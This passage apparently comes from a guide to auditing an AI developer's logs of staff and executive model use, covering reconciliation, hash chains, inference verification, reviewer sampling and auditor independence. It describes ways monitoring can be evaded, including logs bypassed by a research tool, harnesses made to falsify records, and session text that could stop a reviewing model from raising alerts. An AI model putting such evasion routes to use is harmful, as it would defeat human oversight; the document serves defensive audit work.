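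The auditor then compares the log with other records of the same activity. This comparison is most useful when the people who keep the other records cannot change the log.

| Record | Who might keep it | What a mismatch can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Request meters on the model servers | Infrastructure team | Requests that reached a model and left no usage record |
| Accounts of computing jobs | Cluster team or a cloud company | Jobs that ran a model away from the usual servers |
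| Storage logs of who read the weights | Storage team | A copy of a model that someone loaded elsewhere |
| Sign-in records | IT department | People who worked on a system but have no usage records there, or records under the name of someone who never signed in |

A mismatch is a reason to ask questions, but it may have an innocent explanation. For example, a researcher who signed in to a cluster on 40 days but has no usage records may have been preparing data.

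The best evidence that such comparisons work on AI records comes from *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which studied harnesses, the programs that run an AI agent and record what it did. None of the 16 agent frameworks the researchers examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. They therefore kept a second record, outside the harness, of every message between harness and model and every program the harness started. Scripts then compared the two records for items that appeared in only one. On 84 runs for which the researchers had fixed the rules in advance, the scripts found 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and raised no false alarms on the unaltered records. They also found that one widely used harness had accidentally left some of the model's actions out of its record on 19 of 28 runs. In an earlier round, human readers who saw only the harness's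 records recognized just 37% of the altered ones.

The tasks in that study lasted at most seven minutes, and the method assumes that whoever runs the second record is honest. The researchers checked that assumption by comparing their record with copies held by the company that supplied the model, and all 708 calls matched. A developer has no such outside copy of its own staff's use, unless a cloud company that hosts the model has records covering some of it.

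### A worked reconciliation

Suppose a developer's model servers count 400,000,000 internal requests between January and March, while the usage log holds 399,200,000 entries. The log is missing 800,000 requests, twice the 0.1% tolerance (400,000 requests) that the developer and the auditor agreed on.

The developer explains 780,000 of the unlogged requests as automatic checks, in which a monitoring program sends the servers a fixed prompt to see whether they respond. The auditor tests this explanation against the program's settings and records. The settings call for six checks a minute, or 777,600 in 90 days, and the records show another 2,400 after restarts. The requests also all have the same prompt and come from the program's account, so the auditor accepts them as documented exceptions.

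The remaining 20,000 requests come from a research tool that calls the servers directly, bypassing the system that writes the log. They are 0.005% of all requests, well within the tolerance, so an auditor who looked only at the total would pass the log. A breakdown by access path would show that the tool's requests are missing.

| Access path | Requests at the servers | Log entries | Missing | Share of the path missing |
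|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | 250,000,000 | 250,000,000 | 0 | 0% |
| Chat tool | 120,000,000 | 120,000,000 | 0 | 0% |
| Internal API | 29,200,000 | 29,200,000 | 0 | 0% |
| Automatic checks | 780,000 | 0 | 780,000 | 100%, documented |
| Research tool | 20,000 | 0 | 20,000 | 100% |
| Total | 400,000,000 | 399,200,000 | 800,000 | 0.2% |

The log contains nothing from the research tool. Twenty thousand requests are enough for serious misuse. An executive who sent 50 requests every day for a quarter would make 4,500, about 0.001% of the total. A tolerance of 400,000 would therefore allow the requests of 88 such people to go unlogged.

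The developer should therefore set a tolerance for missing log entries on each access path. A few lost entries from a busy chat tool are probably a technical fault, but a path that logs nothing is a failed control however little it is used, and no tolerance should apply to it. For unreleased and helpful-only models, traffic may be low enough for the auditor to ask about every missing request.

The unit of measurement can also change the result. If an ordinary request averages 2,000 tokens and each request from the research tool uses 100,000, the tool accounts for about 0.25% of all tokens. The gap is then well outside the tolerance when measured in tokens, although it was far inside when measured in requests.

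Comparing totals can also miss errors that cancel out. If the coding agent had written 20,000 entries twice after a network fault, the log would have held 399,220,000 entries and the unexplained gap would have been zero. Matching individual requests to log entries avoids this. Each server can give each request a number that the log entry must repeat, and the auditor then looks for numbers with no entry or two entries.

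Server meters can't detect use of the weights on another machine, so the auditor also needs records of computing jobs. Researchers on arms-control-style agreements for AI have proposed a strict form of this test called compute accounting. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the workloads that a developer declares and verifies must add up to the total capacity of its data centers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that the operator uses this accounting to argue that too little unverified chip time remains for a violation.

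That argument works for large training runs, but running a finished model takes far less computing power. A server with eight chips that ran all quarter would use 17,280 chip-hours, which is 0.008% of the capacity of a fleet of 100,000 chips. Idle time and failed jobs would easily hide it. Job accounts are more useful to an auditor when read together with the storage logs. Any job that read a frontier model's weights should have usage records or a documented reason for having none, such as being a training run.

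Network traffic could provide another independent record. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes taps that would log random samples of the data going into and out of AI chips, but predicts substantial challenges at every place inspectors might install them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device at the data center's boundary, but focuses on requests from external customers. Neither method is ready for an ordinary audit of staff use.

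### Running test sessions

In a test session, the auditor knows a use took place because the auditor started it. The auditor, or an employee the auditor is watching, sends a prompt that includes a random phrase and writes down the time, account, model and access path. Later, the auditor searches the log for the phrase and checks every field of the entry.

Suppose the auditor runs ten sessions on each of 12 paths, spread over the quarter, and 118 of the 120 appear in the log. If the two missing sessions used the same path, the auditor should investigate that path before reporting a success rate of 98%.

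Test sessions should resemble ordinary work. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes that auditors of commercial AI services send random queries while behaving like any other user, so that the provider cannot give them special treatment. At an AI developer, the staff who run the logging system should not know which sessions are tests. The auditor should also use the accounts most likely to have unusual settings. A session on the chief executive's own account, with the chief executive present, is better evidence than one on an account the IT department created for the audit.

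The draft criteria also cover logging failures, and an auditor can use a controlled test to check whether they are met. An engineer interrupts the log on one path at an agreed time, and the auditor sees whether the path stops accepting requests or switches to a backup log within 15 minutes.

Test sessions cover only the paths the auditor knows about, and each shows only that logging worked at that moment. Someone could change an account's settings the next day, so the auditor also has to examine the history of changes. A specialist who spends weeks trying to get around the log, as METR's David Rein did with Anthropic's agent monitoring, may find paths that nobody had listed.

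### A hash chain with three entries

Another test checks whether anyone has changed an entry since the system wrote it. Many logs guard against this with a hash chain, in which each entry's code depends on its text and the previous entry's code. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple version that starts with a fixed value and computes each code with SHA-256, a widely used hash standard.

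In a simple example, each entry records the number of words in a prompt. The entry's code is the last three digits of the sum of that number and 31 times the previous code. The first entry uses 1 as the previous code.

| Entry | Words | Calculation | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Ana | 120 | 1 × 31 + 120 = 151 | 151 |
| 2, Ben | 300 | 151 × 31 + 300 = 4,981 | 981 |
| 3, Ana | 50 | 981 × 31 + 50 = 30,461 | 461 |

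If Ben changes his entry from 300 words to 30, an auditor who repeats the calculation gets 711 for entry 2, but the log has 981. If Ben also changes that code to 711, the calculation for entry 3 gives 091, but the log has 461. If he instead deletes his entry, entry 3 follows entry 1 and its code should be 731, not 461. With a real hash, it is much harder to find a change that keeps the codes matching than it is with this arithmetic.

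Someone with full control of the log can still alter it. Ben could change his entry and recalculate every code after it, producing a consistent chain that ends in 091. Anyone could also remove entry 3, because a chain that stops at 981 is as valid as one that stops at 461. *BioFirewall* (2026), a system for screening genetic designs by AI agents, acknowledges both weaknesses in its own log.

The remedy, which engineers call anchoring, is to keep the latest code somewhere that the log's administrators cannot reach. If the auditor noted the code 461 at the end of the quarter, neither altered chain would match it. According to *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which uses anchoring for robots, the interval between anchors determines how much recent history could disappear without being detected immediately. A developer that anchored its log once a day could lose up to a day of entries this way.

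Anchoring cannot help if the system never wrote an entry. If Ben's session had bypassed the log, the chain would run from 151 to 731, and every code would be correct. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to a real harness and made the harness falsify its record while writing, by omitting the model's reply in 14 runs and inventing a sentence in 14 others. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a tamper-evident logging system for agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

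Hash chains can also let a developer delete text while keeping the log for longer. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), an authorization system for agents, the chain covers a hash of each session's content instead of the content itself, so the system can erase old text and the chain still passes verification. A developer could use this design to delete full prompts after two years and keep the remaining fields for six, as the draft criteria require.

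### Recomputing recorded outputs

A log can have an entry for every session and still be wrong about some of them. For example, an entry might name the standard version of a model when the user had the helpful-only one. Research on inference verification develops ways to check whether a recorded output came from the model named in the record. Most of it is meant for customers who suspect a provider of substituting a cheaper model.

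A language model writes one token at a time. It scores the possible tokens and chooses among them partly at random, using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. Anyone with the same model, prompt and seed should get nearly the same text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes how to use this to check recorded outputs. The verifier runs the recorded prompt and answer through a trusted copy of the model and works out which token the model would have chosen at each position. If the recorded token differs, the verifier measures how far its score fell short of the expected token's. Different chips and software round numbers differently, so some tokens differ even in honest runs, but more than 98% match. The verifier averages the shortfalls over many tokens and flags the batch if the average is higher than honest runs produce.

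The researchers tested this on three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. With a threshold that would wrongly flag at most 1% of honest batches, they could reliably detect a heavily compressed copy of a model from a few hundred tokens. Subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. When they accepted runs on different chips as honest, their standard score could not reliably detect the smallest changes to the largest model, but another way of combining the scores could.

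Another variant stores a small fingerprint of the model's internal activity. In tests, it needed only two tokens to detect the compressed copy, and it works without the seed. But a fingerprint shows only that a text is consistent with the model, so someone could write a false conversation, run it through the model afterwards and store the matching fingerprint.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) applies the seed method to detecting attackers who hide stolen weights in a model's answers. The check runs on a separate server, so that an attacker who controls the production system does not also control the verification. An auditor would want the same separation.

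*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) aims for an exact match, so that the result would be a pass or fail. The developer must record the type of chip, the exact weights, how it split the work among chips, the software versions and how many requests each chip processed together. Only the last of these changes much from moment to moment. In tests on parts of a small model, Cankaya's software ran on ordinary processors and exactly reproduced the calculations of four types of NVIDIA chip. He calculates that recomputing 3,200 randomly chosen records would give a 96% chance of catching at least one false record if 0.1% were false, and that 32,000 would give the same chance if 0.01% were. The work might need from a few dozen to a few thousand processors.

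That simulation covers a model with 4 billion parameters and a simpler design than most frontier models have. It works only for NVIDIA chips, and some compressed model formats give results that nobody can reproduce exactly.

Both kinds of recomputation also need the model's weights, which a developer is unlikely to hand to an accountant. An auditor could supervise the check on the developer's own machines. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) instead recomputes selected blocks of the model inside protected hardware. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims for a proof that anyone could check on an ordinary processor without seeing the weights, but the proof would show only that a valid computation exists, not which chip ran it. If an insider replaced the record of a harmful session with the record of a harmless one that the model really produced, the false record would probably pass all of these checks.

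Some methods would also need extra storage. *IMMACULATE* needs about one kilobyte of extra data per token, so a session of 100,000 tokens would add about 100 megabytes, roughly 250 times the size of its text.

In a 2027 audit, recomputation could help only with checking the model version on a sample of records, and only if the developer already stores the seeds and settings. It should not be the main evidence for an opinion. Karvonen and colleagues deliberately changed compression, randomness and seeds, but they did not test a differently trained version of the same model, so it is unclear how well their method would distinguish a helpful-only version from the standard one. To detect subtle changes, their seed method judges thousands of tokens together, so it may not show which short session's record is false.

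### Tracing an agent's requests to a person

The draft criteria require each record to name a person, even when an agent made the request. This can go wrong, as in one of Zhao's invented cases, where an agent's signed log passes verification and shows three emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the extra email outside its logged route, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the account. Because people and the agent could share the account, the records do not show who sent the email. The same question arises when agents share one service account.

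Compliance guidance cited in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) recommends logging each event when it happens. An entry reconstructed at the end of a long task may depend on what the agent reports about itself.

The strongest evidence of who authorized an agent comes from a system the agent does not control. Zhao distinguishes a confirmation in the agent's own chat window from a grant, which is a permission issued by a separate authorization server. In one example, the server logged a signed-in user's approval to send a particular file to a particular recipient, and the gateway logged that delivery four seconds later. For model use, a grant could name the person, the agent, the models it may call and an expiry date. It could cover a whole task, so an engineer would not have to approve each of thousands of requests.

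The auditor selects agents' requests from the server's records, since the log may have left some out. The auditor traces each request to its grant and then to the person's sign-in, and checks that the grant came before the request and covered the model. In a test session, the auditor can also start a coding agent, have it start three more, and look for records from all four under the auditor's name. Zhao leaves responsibility in such chains to future work, so the developer needs its own rule. A simple one is that every new agent must carry the identifier of the original grant.

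Agents that run on a schedule need a separate check. If a program starts an agent every night under a grant from an engineer who left the company in January, the records may still name her in March, although she has nothing to do with the agent's requests. The auditor can find such cases by comparing the names in the log with the personnel list, and should treat each one as a deviation.

Even a valid grant identifies only an account, so if an executive's assistant signs in with the executive's password, every record will list the executive as the user. Sign-in records may reveal some of these cases, for instance when the same account is active in two cities within an hour.

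## Testing retention and review, including executives' use

Even if every session was logged on the day it took place, the developer may have since deleted some entries, and perhaps nobody reviewed any of them. Ordinary audit methods can test retention and review for most staff. Executives' use needs to be tested separately, because executives have power over the people who run the log and those who review it.

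### Whether the records still exist

The auditor first checks the settings that delete records. The draft criteria call for keeping full text for two years and everything else for six, so every system that stores part of a record must keep that part for at least the required period. The auditor also checks size limits, because some systems overwrite their oldest entries when storage fills up, even if those entries haven't reached their deletion date.

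The current retention setting is weak evidence of what it was last month. Suppose the log was set to keep entries for 730 days in the first half of 2027, except from March 3 to March 10, when someone cut the period to 30 days. During that week the system would have deleted all of January's sessions and the first week of February's. An auditor who checked the setting in July would see 730 days. The auditor therefore needs the storage system's history of changes to the setting, and should ask who approved each one and why.

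Next, the auditor tries to retrieve records from early in the period. As in the search for missing entries, the auditor picks requests from the model servers' records, but for early January, and asks the developer for the full text of each. The developer must also decrypt the text, since a record is lost if nobody still has the key.

If the developer cannot find a record, the auditor should normally count it as a deviation. GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), written for audits of federal agencies, applies that rule to any item the auditor cannot test, unless other evidence can replace it. The auditor also has to consider whether the reason the record is missing suggests fraud. For a confidential legal session, the outside lawyer who holds the record could confirm that it exists and that its hash matches the one in the log.

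A sample of January's requests would show widespread deletion but would probably miss the removal of a dozen entries. If the developer anchors its hash chain, the auditor can use the saved hashes to check for such small deletions. Otherwise, the auditor can record the number of entries on each access path at the end of each month and recount them at the end of the period.

In a first engagement, nobody can yet show that records last for two years. If the developer began keeping full records in January 2027 and the period ends in June, the oldest record is six months old. The auditor can test only the retention settings and the protection against deletion, for example by watching the owner of the cloud account try to delete an entry or shorten its retention period.

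The auditor also has to test legal holds, which are instructions to keep certain records past their normal deletion date because of a lawsuit or investigation. The company's lawyers and independent directors supply a list of open matters, and the auditor compares it with the holds in the storage system. If an investigation began on May 4 and its hold on May 19, the system could have deleted evidence during those 15 days. To check that holds work, the auditor can create two identical test records that expire after one day and place a hold on one of them. Two days later, only the held record should remain. The auditor should also find out who can lift a hold, because an executive under investigation should not be able to lift one or order a subordinate to.

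### Whether reviewers do their work

A name and date beside each session in a review log may show only that someone clicked a button. The PCAOB staff's *Considerations for Audits of Internal Control over Financial Reporting* (2013) makes this point about managers' reviews of financial figures, stating that checking for a sign-off provides "little or no evidence by itself" that the control is effective. The Center for Audit Quality (2019) adds that asking management is not enough either.

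In their 2010 inspections, PCAOB inspectors found that in 46 of the 309 internal control audits they examined (15%), the auditor had too little evidence for the opinion. Weak testing of management reviews was a common failure.

To test reviews of flagged sessions, the auditor follows a sample of alerts from start to finish. Suppose the monitoring software raised 6,000 alerts between January and June. The auditor picks alerts from the software's own output instead of the reviewers' queue, because some alerts may never have reached the queue. For each one, the auditor finds out:

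- when the alert reached a reviewer
- whether the reviewer opened the transcript
- what the reviewer's notes and decision were
- whether an unclear or mismatched session went to the independent directors, and how quickly

If a reviewer marked a session as matching its stated purpose without opening the transcript, that is a deviation even if the session was harmless. The auditor should also ask whether the reviewer could have recognized a problem, because a compliance officer with no technical training might pass a session in which a researcher secretly trained a model to favor one person.

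Following an alert shows that somebody reviewed it, but not how well. To test the quality of the reviews, a specialist on the audit team judges a sample of the same sessions without seeing the first reviewer's decisions, as the developer's own second reviewer would. Some disagreement is normal, but it is serious if the first reviewer cleared an act on the developer's list of prohibited uses.

Most staff sessions are probably harmless, so the repeated sample may contain no misuse, in which case it shows little about how the reviewers would treat a harmful session. The PCAOB's staff similarly warn that an auditor cannot infer that a control works from the absence of errors in other tests.

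The auditor can test retention and review by planting test cases. With the independent directors' agreement, a few employees run sessions that look like misuse but do no harm. One might ask a model to plan an attack on a decoy network set up by the security team, and another might ask it to draft a scheme for hiding a project from the board. The reviewers know that tests may occur but not when. One director holds a list of the tests so that the developer can stop an escalation before wrongly accusing an employee. The developer keeps the records afterwards and labels them as tests.

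If the reviewers catch 17 cases out of 20, their measured failure rate is 15%. The real rate may well be higher, because a careful insider would split a harmful request over many dull sessions and give each a believable purpose. The auditor should include some hard cases and report the results for easy and hard cases separately.

### What a sample of 59 can establish

Auditors usually test a frequent control on a random sample. If they expect no failures, they commonly test about 59 items. If none fail, they can conclude with 95% confidence that the control fails less than 5% of the time.

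If reviewers mishandled 5% of sessions, the chance that all 59 sampled reviews were sound would be 0.95^59, or about 4.8%. A clean sample would therefore be unlikely, and even less likely at a higher failure rate. With 58 reviews the chance is 5.1%, which GAO accepts as close enough. GAO usually tests controls at 90% confidence with 45 items, because auditors generally have other evidence. With usage records there may be little other evidence about review, so 95% confidence is the better choice.

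The size of the population hardly matters once it exceeds a few thousand, so a sample of 59 is enough for 10,000 reviews or a million. Failures in the sample matter a great deal. The first limit below follows from the calculation above, and the others come from an AICPA table reproduced in McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*.

| Sample result | Failure rate in the sample | Upper limit with 95% confidence |
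|---|---|---|
| 59 reviews, none mishandled | 0% | Just under 5% |
| 60 reviews, 1 mishandled | 1.7% | 7.7% |
| 60 reviews, 2 mishandled | 3.3% | 10.2% |
| 20 planted cases, 3 missed | 15% | 34.4% |

The last row applies only to misuse that resembles the planted cases, because nobody drew them at random from real misuse.

An auditor who finds one mishandled review might want to draw another 59 and hope for a clean result. GAO tells its auditors to consult a sampling specialist first, because the standard tables no longer apply to a sample expanded after a bad result. A larger sample also won't help if the auditor misjudges the reviews in it. *AS 2315*, the PCAOB's sampling standard, calls this nonsampling risk and relies on planning and supervision to reduce it.

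A sample of 59 sessions is very unlikely to catch rare misuse. Suppose staff held 1,000,000 sessions during the period and 20 of them were improper. A random sample of 59 would have only about a 0.12% chance of including even one of the 20. To have a 95% chance, the auditor would need to read about 139,000 sessions, or 13.9% of the total.

The developer's own random reviews have the same problem. At 200 a month, reviewers read 1,200 random sessions in six months, which gives them about a 2.4% chance of reading one of the 20. These reviews may still deter some people, and they produce decisions that an auditor can check.

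Sampling therefore suits checks on frequent tasks where errors are scattered, such as whether reviewers meet their deadlines or whether entries contain all the required fields. It does not suit a search for a few deliberate acts. Better methods for that include running automated tests on every record, reviewing suspicious sessions, planting test cases and, if the group is small enough, reading everything.

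### Reviews done by software

An ordinary session of 2,500 words takes about ten minutes to read. Reading a million sessions would take 167,000 hours, or about 80 people working for a year. A large developer will therefore use software, probably an AI model, to read every session and pass the suspicious ones to people.

The auditor first checks how the software is configured, including which access paths send it sessions, what it looks for, how suspicious a session must be to raise an alert, and which accounts it ignores. The list of ignored accounts deserves particular attention, because putting an account on it has the same effect as exempting that account from review. The alert threshold also matters, because a review is less precise when its threshold for investigating is high, as the PCAOB's staff note.

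Software that applies a fixed rule gives the same answer every time, so an auditor can test it once and then check whether anyone has changed it. A model that reviews sessions may give different answers about the same session, and text in a session might cause it not to raise an alert. The auditor should run the same test sessions several times and include some that contain instructions addressed to the model. If the developer changed the model, its instructions or the threshold partway through the period under examination, the auditor needs separate results for before and after the change.

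Then the auditor measures the software's misses and false alarms. To measure misses, the auditor runs the software on sessions that specialists have already judged. If it fails to flag 10 of 200 harmful ones, the miss rate is 5%, with an upper limit of 8.4%. To measure false alarms, the auditor checks what reviewers decided about alerts from actual use. If only 30 of the 6,000 alerts were genuine, reviewers closed 199 harmless alerts for each genuine one and may have fallen into the habit of closing them all.

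Test sessions may differ from real ones, so the auditor also needs to read some real sessions that raised no alert. A random sample gives little assurance, because even if the auditor reads 1,000 sessions and finds nothing improper, up to 0.3% of the 994,000 sessions without alerts, or about 3,000, could still be improper. Sessions that fell just short of the alert threshold are more useful to read, because misses are most likely there.

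U.S. Bank ran this kind of test on its software for detecting money laundering, then ignored the results and stopped testing. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, in *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*, the bank capped the number of alerts based on staffing instead of risk. When employees examined transactions just outside the limits, they regularly found that the bank should have reported more than 25% of them to the authorities, and as many as 80%. The bank also hid the caps from its regulator, and one employee left references to limited resources out of the minutes of a meeting.

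When the bank later reanalyzed six months of transactions, it found another 24,179 alerts and filed 2,121 more suspicious activity reports. In February 2018 its parent company agreed to pay a $528 million penalty. According to a U.S. Department of Justice filing, the bank had only 32 investigators when its assets exceeded $340 billion, and it never had its monitoring software independently validated.

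An auditor can check for a cap on alerts by comparing the number of alerts with the amount of use. If staff sessions doubled between January and June while the software kept raising 50 alerts a day, someone has probably limited the alerts. The auditor should also ask whether the developer has run tests below the alert threshold, what it found and, if it stopped running them, who decided to stop.

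### Executives as a separate population

Suppose 12 executives held 3,000 of the company's million sessions. A random sample of 59 sessions from the whole company would have an 84% chance of including none of theirs, so the auditor could report excellent results without examining any executive's use.

GAO's manual treats each location as a separate population with its own sample where controls differ or the auditor needs separate conclusions. Although the rule concerns offices in different places, it also fits executives' sessions, because the draft criteria send them to a different reviewer and readers will want a separate conclusion about them.

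With only 3,000 sessions, the auditor can check them all. A script can check that every record exists, has all its fields and its full text, and carries a decision from the reviewer whom the independent directors appointed. The audit team then reads the sessions, which takes about 500 hours at ten minutes each. Outside lawyers can read those that involve legal advice. A sample of 59 sessions would be cheaper, but if 20 of the 3,000 were improper, the sample would have only about a one in three chance of including any of them. If only one were improper, the chance would be 2%.

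The draft criteria select executives' sessions for review in the same way as everyone else's, so most would go unread until the auditor arrived. The developer should change the rule so that the directors' reviewer reads every executive session each month. This would take about half of one person's working time over six months.

Testing every session also changes which errors the auditor can treat as small. Suppose the script finds that 14 of the 3,000 sessions have no review decision. That failure rate, under 0.5%, would be trivial in a test of ordinary staff. But if all 14 sessions were the chief financial officer's and took place in the week before a board vote, the auditor has to find out what happened.

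The list of executives also needs checking against personnel records and the company's list of who may approve large payments, to see whether anyone with real authority is missing. The group should include assistants, chiefs of staff and agents that executives start, because an executive can easily work through them. It is much harder to catch an executive who asks a trusted engineer elsewhere in the company to run the sessions, because those sessions would be among the other 997,000 and might not name the executive.

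### Management override

Accountants call it "management override" when managers get around controls that work on everyone else. An earlier version of the PCAOB's fraud standard says managers are in a unique position to commit fraud because they can override controls that "otherwise appear to be operating effectively". An auditor who tests the controls on ordinary staff and finds them sound therefore learns little about whether an executive went around them.

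Financial auditors test for management override by examining the records where it would leave a trace. The PCAOB requires them to examine journal entries and other adjustments, according to its *Fraud Risk Resources*, and its *Audit Focus* on journal entries describes fraud through unauthorized entries and through adjustments outside the normal ledger. For usage records, the equivalents are changes to the log, its deletion settings, the review software, the list of ignored accounts and the reviewers' access. There should be few enough of these changes to examine them all. The auditor should check management's explanation for each against a source that management does not control, such as a cloud provider's log of administrator actions.

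The auditor then works out who could make such a change. The permission system lists the people with administrator rights, and the auditor should add emergency accounts and the owner of the cloud account. The auditor asks whose orders each person on the list follows. Requiring two people to approve a change offers little protection if one of them lets an AI agent approve under their account. In one test, a senior manager working with the auditor asks an administrator to turn off logging for an afternoon, and the auditor checks whether the administrator refuses and reports the request.

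The person who reviews the chief executive's use of the models needs to be independent in practice as well as on paper. The auditor can read the reviewer's contract, find out who sets the reviewer's pay and budget, and speak to the reviewer without management present. If the reviewer had to ask the chief executive's office for access to the transcripts, appointment by the directors does much less to ensure that independence.

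The auditor should also check that bad news reaches the directors by comparing the reviewer's list of escalations with the committee's papers and minutes, and by asking the directors what they did about each case. Under GAO's manual, an auditor who finds signs of misuse and suspects that management is involved reports to the next higher level of authority. If there is none, or the auditor doubts that anyone there will act, the auditor considers getting legal advice. At an AI developer, the auditor should report any suspicion about the chief executive straight to the independent directors, and should agree on that route before the work starts.

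Warnings from staff may not stop a manager from cutting back on review. FinCEN, the US agency that enforces anti-money-laundering rules, penalized a U.S. Bank official named LaFontaine after his subordinates and regulators had warned him that capping alerts was dangerous. The auditor should therefore interview engineers and reviewers as well as their managers, and ask directly whether anyone has told them to do less.

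### Signs that review is a formality

Some patterns in the review records suggest that nobody is reading the sessions. Each pattern may have an innocent explanation, so the auditor needs a further test before drawing a conclusion.

| Pattern | Possible innocent explanation | Further test |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers decide within seconds | The sessions were one-line questions | Compare each decision time with the session's length and with the record of when the reviewer opened it |
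| No escalation in a year | Staff hardly ever misuse the models | See whether reviewers escalate planted cases |
| Identical notes on hundreds of sessions | A template for routine cases | Read the sessions behind the notes |
| Most decisions fall on the last day of the month | A backlog after a holiday | Look at several other months |
| The number of alerts never changes | Steady use | Compare with the number of sessions and look for a cap |

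A year without escalations would be especially hard to explain under the draft criteria, which require reviewers to escalate unclear sessions as well as bad ones. Reviewers who handled 12,000 alerts that year would have had to judge every one clearly acceptable.

Uber's monitoring of its employees shows how far a company's practice can fall short of its statements. In November 2014, after reports that staff had misused riders' location data, Uber stated that access to accounts was "being closely monitored and audited by data security specialists on an ongoing basis". *In the Matter of Uber Technologies, Inc*, from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, alleges that the monitoring system Uber built in December 2014 was not designed or staffed to cover its thousands of workers, and that Uber stopped using it in about August 2015.

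The FTC alleged that from about August 2015 until May 2016, Uber did not promptly follow up on automated alerts about possible misuse of customers' personal data. It also alleged that for about the first six months, Uber monitored access only to the accounts of well-known internal users, such as executives, unless an employee reported a colleague. Executives' data was therefore better protected than the public's. An auditor who had asked Uber in early 2016 for a month of alerts and the follow-up to each would probably have found the problem in a day.

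## Choosing the auditor and giving access to the records

An auditor who tests usage records may have to read executives' conversations with unreleased models, or tell the board that the chief executive bypassed the usage log. The developer therefore needs a firm that is legally allowed to sign the report, has no stake in the result and understands how the models run. It must also give that firm access to some of its most sensitive records.

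### Who may sign

In the United States, state law reserves attestation engagements for licensed certified public accountants (CPAs), as the AICPA's Amy Pawlicki explained on the Journal of Accountancy's podcast. Research groups such as METR and Apollo therefore could not sign an AICPA examination report, even if they knew a developer's systems well. The AICPA has nevertheless noticed software vendors listing audit providers that did not appear to be licensed CPA firms, according to Grant Thornton's *What businesses need to know about SOC 2 developments*.

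Certification bodies issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. They need not be accounting firms, though a firm can be both, as Schellman is. National accreditation bodies check the competence and impartiality of certification bodies that apply. Accreditation is usually voluntary, so a reader should look for it on the certificate.

A license is only the minimum qualification. CPA firms that do this work also undergo peer review, in which other accountants inspect a selection of their past engagements. The developer should ask for the latest peer review report and find out whether the reviewers looked at any technology engagements.

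### Independence

Accountants performing attestation engagements must follow the independence rule in the AICPA's Code of Professional Conduct. The AICPA wrote most of its interpretations of the rule with financial statements in mind. In November 2025, its ethics committee adopted clarifications for other subjects, which apply to engagements that begin on or after June 15, 2026 (AICPA, 2025).

The main change replaces the phrase "period covered by the financial statements" with "period covered by the attest report". NASBA, the association of state accountancy boards, notes in its *Professional Standards Spotlight* (2026) that this period can vary by type of engagement. Mullins writes in *PEEC releases clarifying guidance on independence in SSAE engagements* that the revisions do not change how the Code's requirements are meant to apply.

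Suppose a firm helps a developer design its logging gateway until February 2027 and then offers to examine the logging controls for January to June of that year. The developer should hire a different firm, because this one would be checking its own work, some of it done during the period its report covers.

Job offers are another risk, since an auditor who hopes to join the developer has a reason to please it. A rule effective September 15, 2026 requires an accountant who intends to accept an attestation client's job offer to report it, according to Journal of Accountancy's *PEEC releases guidance on attest client association, simultaneous employment*. The rule also bars a firm's partners and professional employees from holding key positions at a client, with some exceptions, according to a summary by TSCPA, a state society of accountants.

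Large accounting firms may also have business ties with AI developers, such as Deloitte's partnership with Anthropic. Where the Code does not directly address a relationship, the accountant has to identify the threats to independence, judge how serious they are and apply safeguards, according to Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements*. If no safeguard is good enough, the accountant should not do the work. A firm that earned far more from helping customers adopt a developer's models than from auditing that developer would struggle to find an adequate safeguard.

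### Specialists in AI systems

Few accountants could tell whether a job on a computing cluster had loaded a model's weights. A CPA must have the expertise for any service they perform, but can use in-house or outside specialists for part of it. The CPA must still understand the specialists' work well enough to question it, and remains responsible for the opinion.

The accountant also has to judge whether an outside specialist is competent and objective. In 2026 the UK's audit regulator proposed clearer rules on this for ISAE 3000 engagements (Center for Audit Quality, 2026). Objectivity may be harder to establish, because many people who know how frontier models run learned it at the developers, and some still own shares in them. The accountant should ask each specialist about past employers, shareholdings and current job applications. An engineer who left a rival may be a better choice than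 one who left the client, though the client will worry more about protecting its secrets.

According to Journal of Accountancy's *PEEC adopts revised definition of attest engagement team*, the AICPA has revised its definition of the engagement team for engagements that begin on or after December 15, 2026, which can affect who falls under the independence requirements. The accounting firm should determine each specialist's status before the work starts.

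### When the client pays

The developer chooses the auditor, pays the fee and can hire a different firm the next year. SOC 2 reports show how this arrangement can weaken audits when clients mainly want a report quickly.

Dozens of software vendors now sell tools that collect evidence for SOC 2 examinations. Some also refer customers to networks of accounting firms and promise results in weeks or even hours. In the Journal of Accountancy's article on "fast and easy" reports, Terry O'Brien of Schellman describes reports that are "exactly the same, with a different client logo". Pawlicki describes worse allegations, that vendors promised clean opinions and drafted reports that accountants signed without doing any examination.

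O'Brien and the other critics in the article belong to the AICPA's SOC 2 Working Group, but they also work for firms that compete with the high-volume providers. They do not say how many reports were bad. The vendors reply that their tools make SOC 2 more accessible and efficient. Pawlicki herself said that most service organizations hire credible firms.

The contracts between vendors and auditors are a more specific concern. According to the Journal of Accountancy, a vendor may be an auditor's main source of clients, set the examination fee as part of a package or have a right to observe the audit work. Some contracts make the auditor pay the vendor for access to evidence. An accountant who depends on a vendor in these ways has a reason not to tell clients that the vendor's tool misses something. Under the AICPA's ethics guidance, an accountant should decline or discontinue an engagement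 if such an arrangement would prevent compliance with professional standards.

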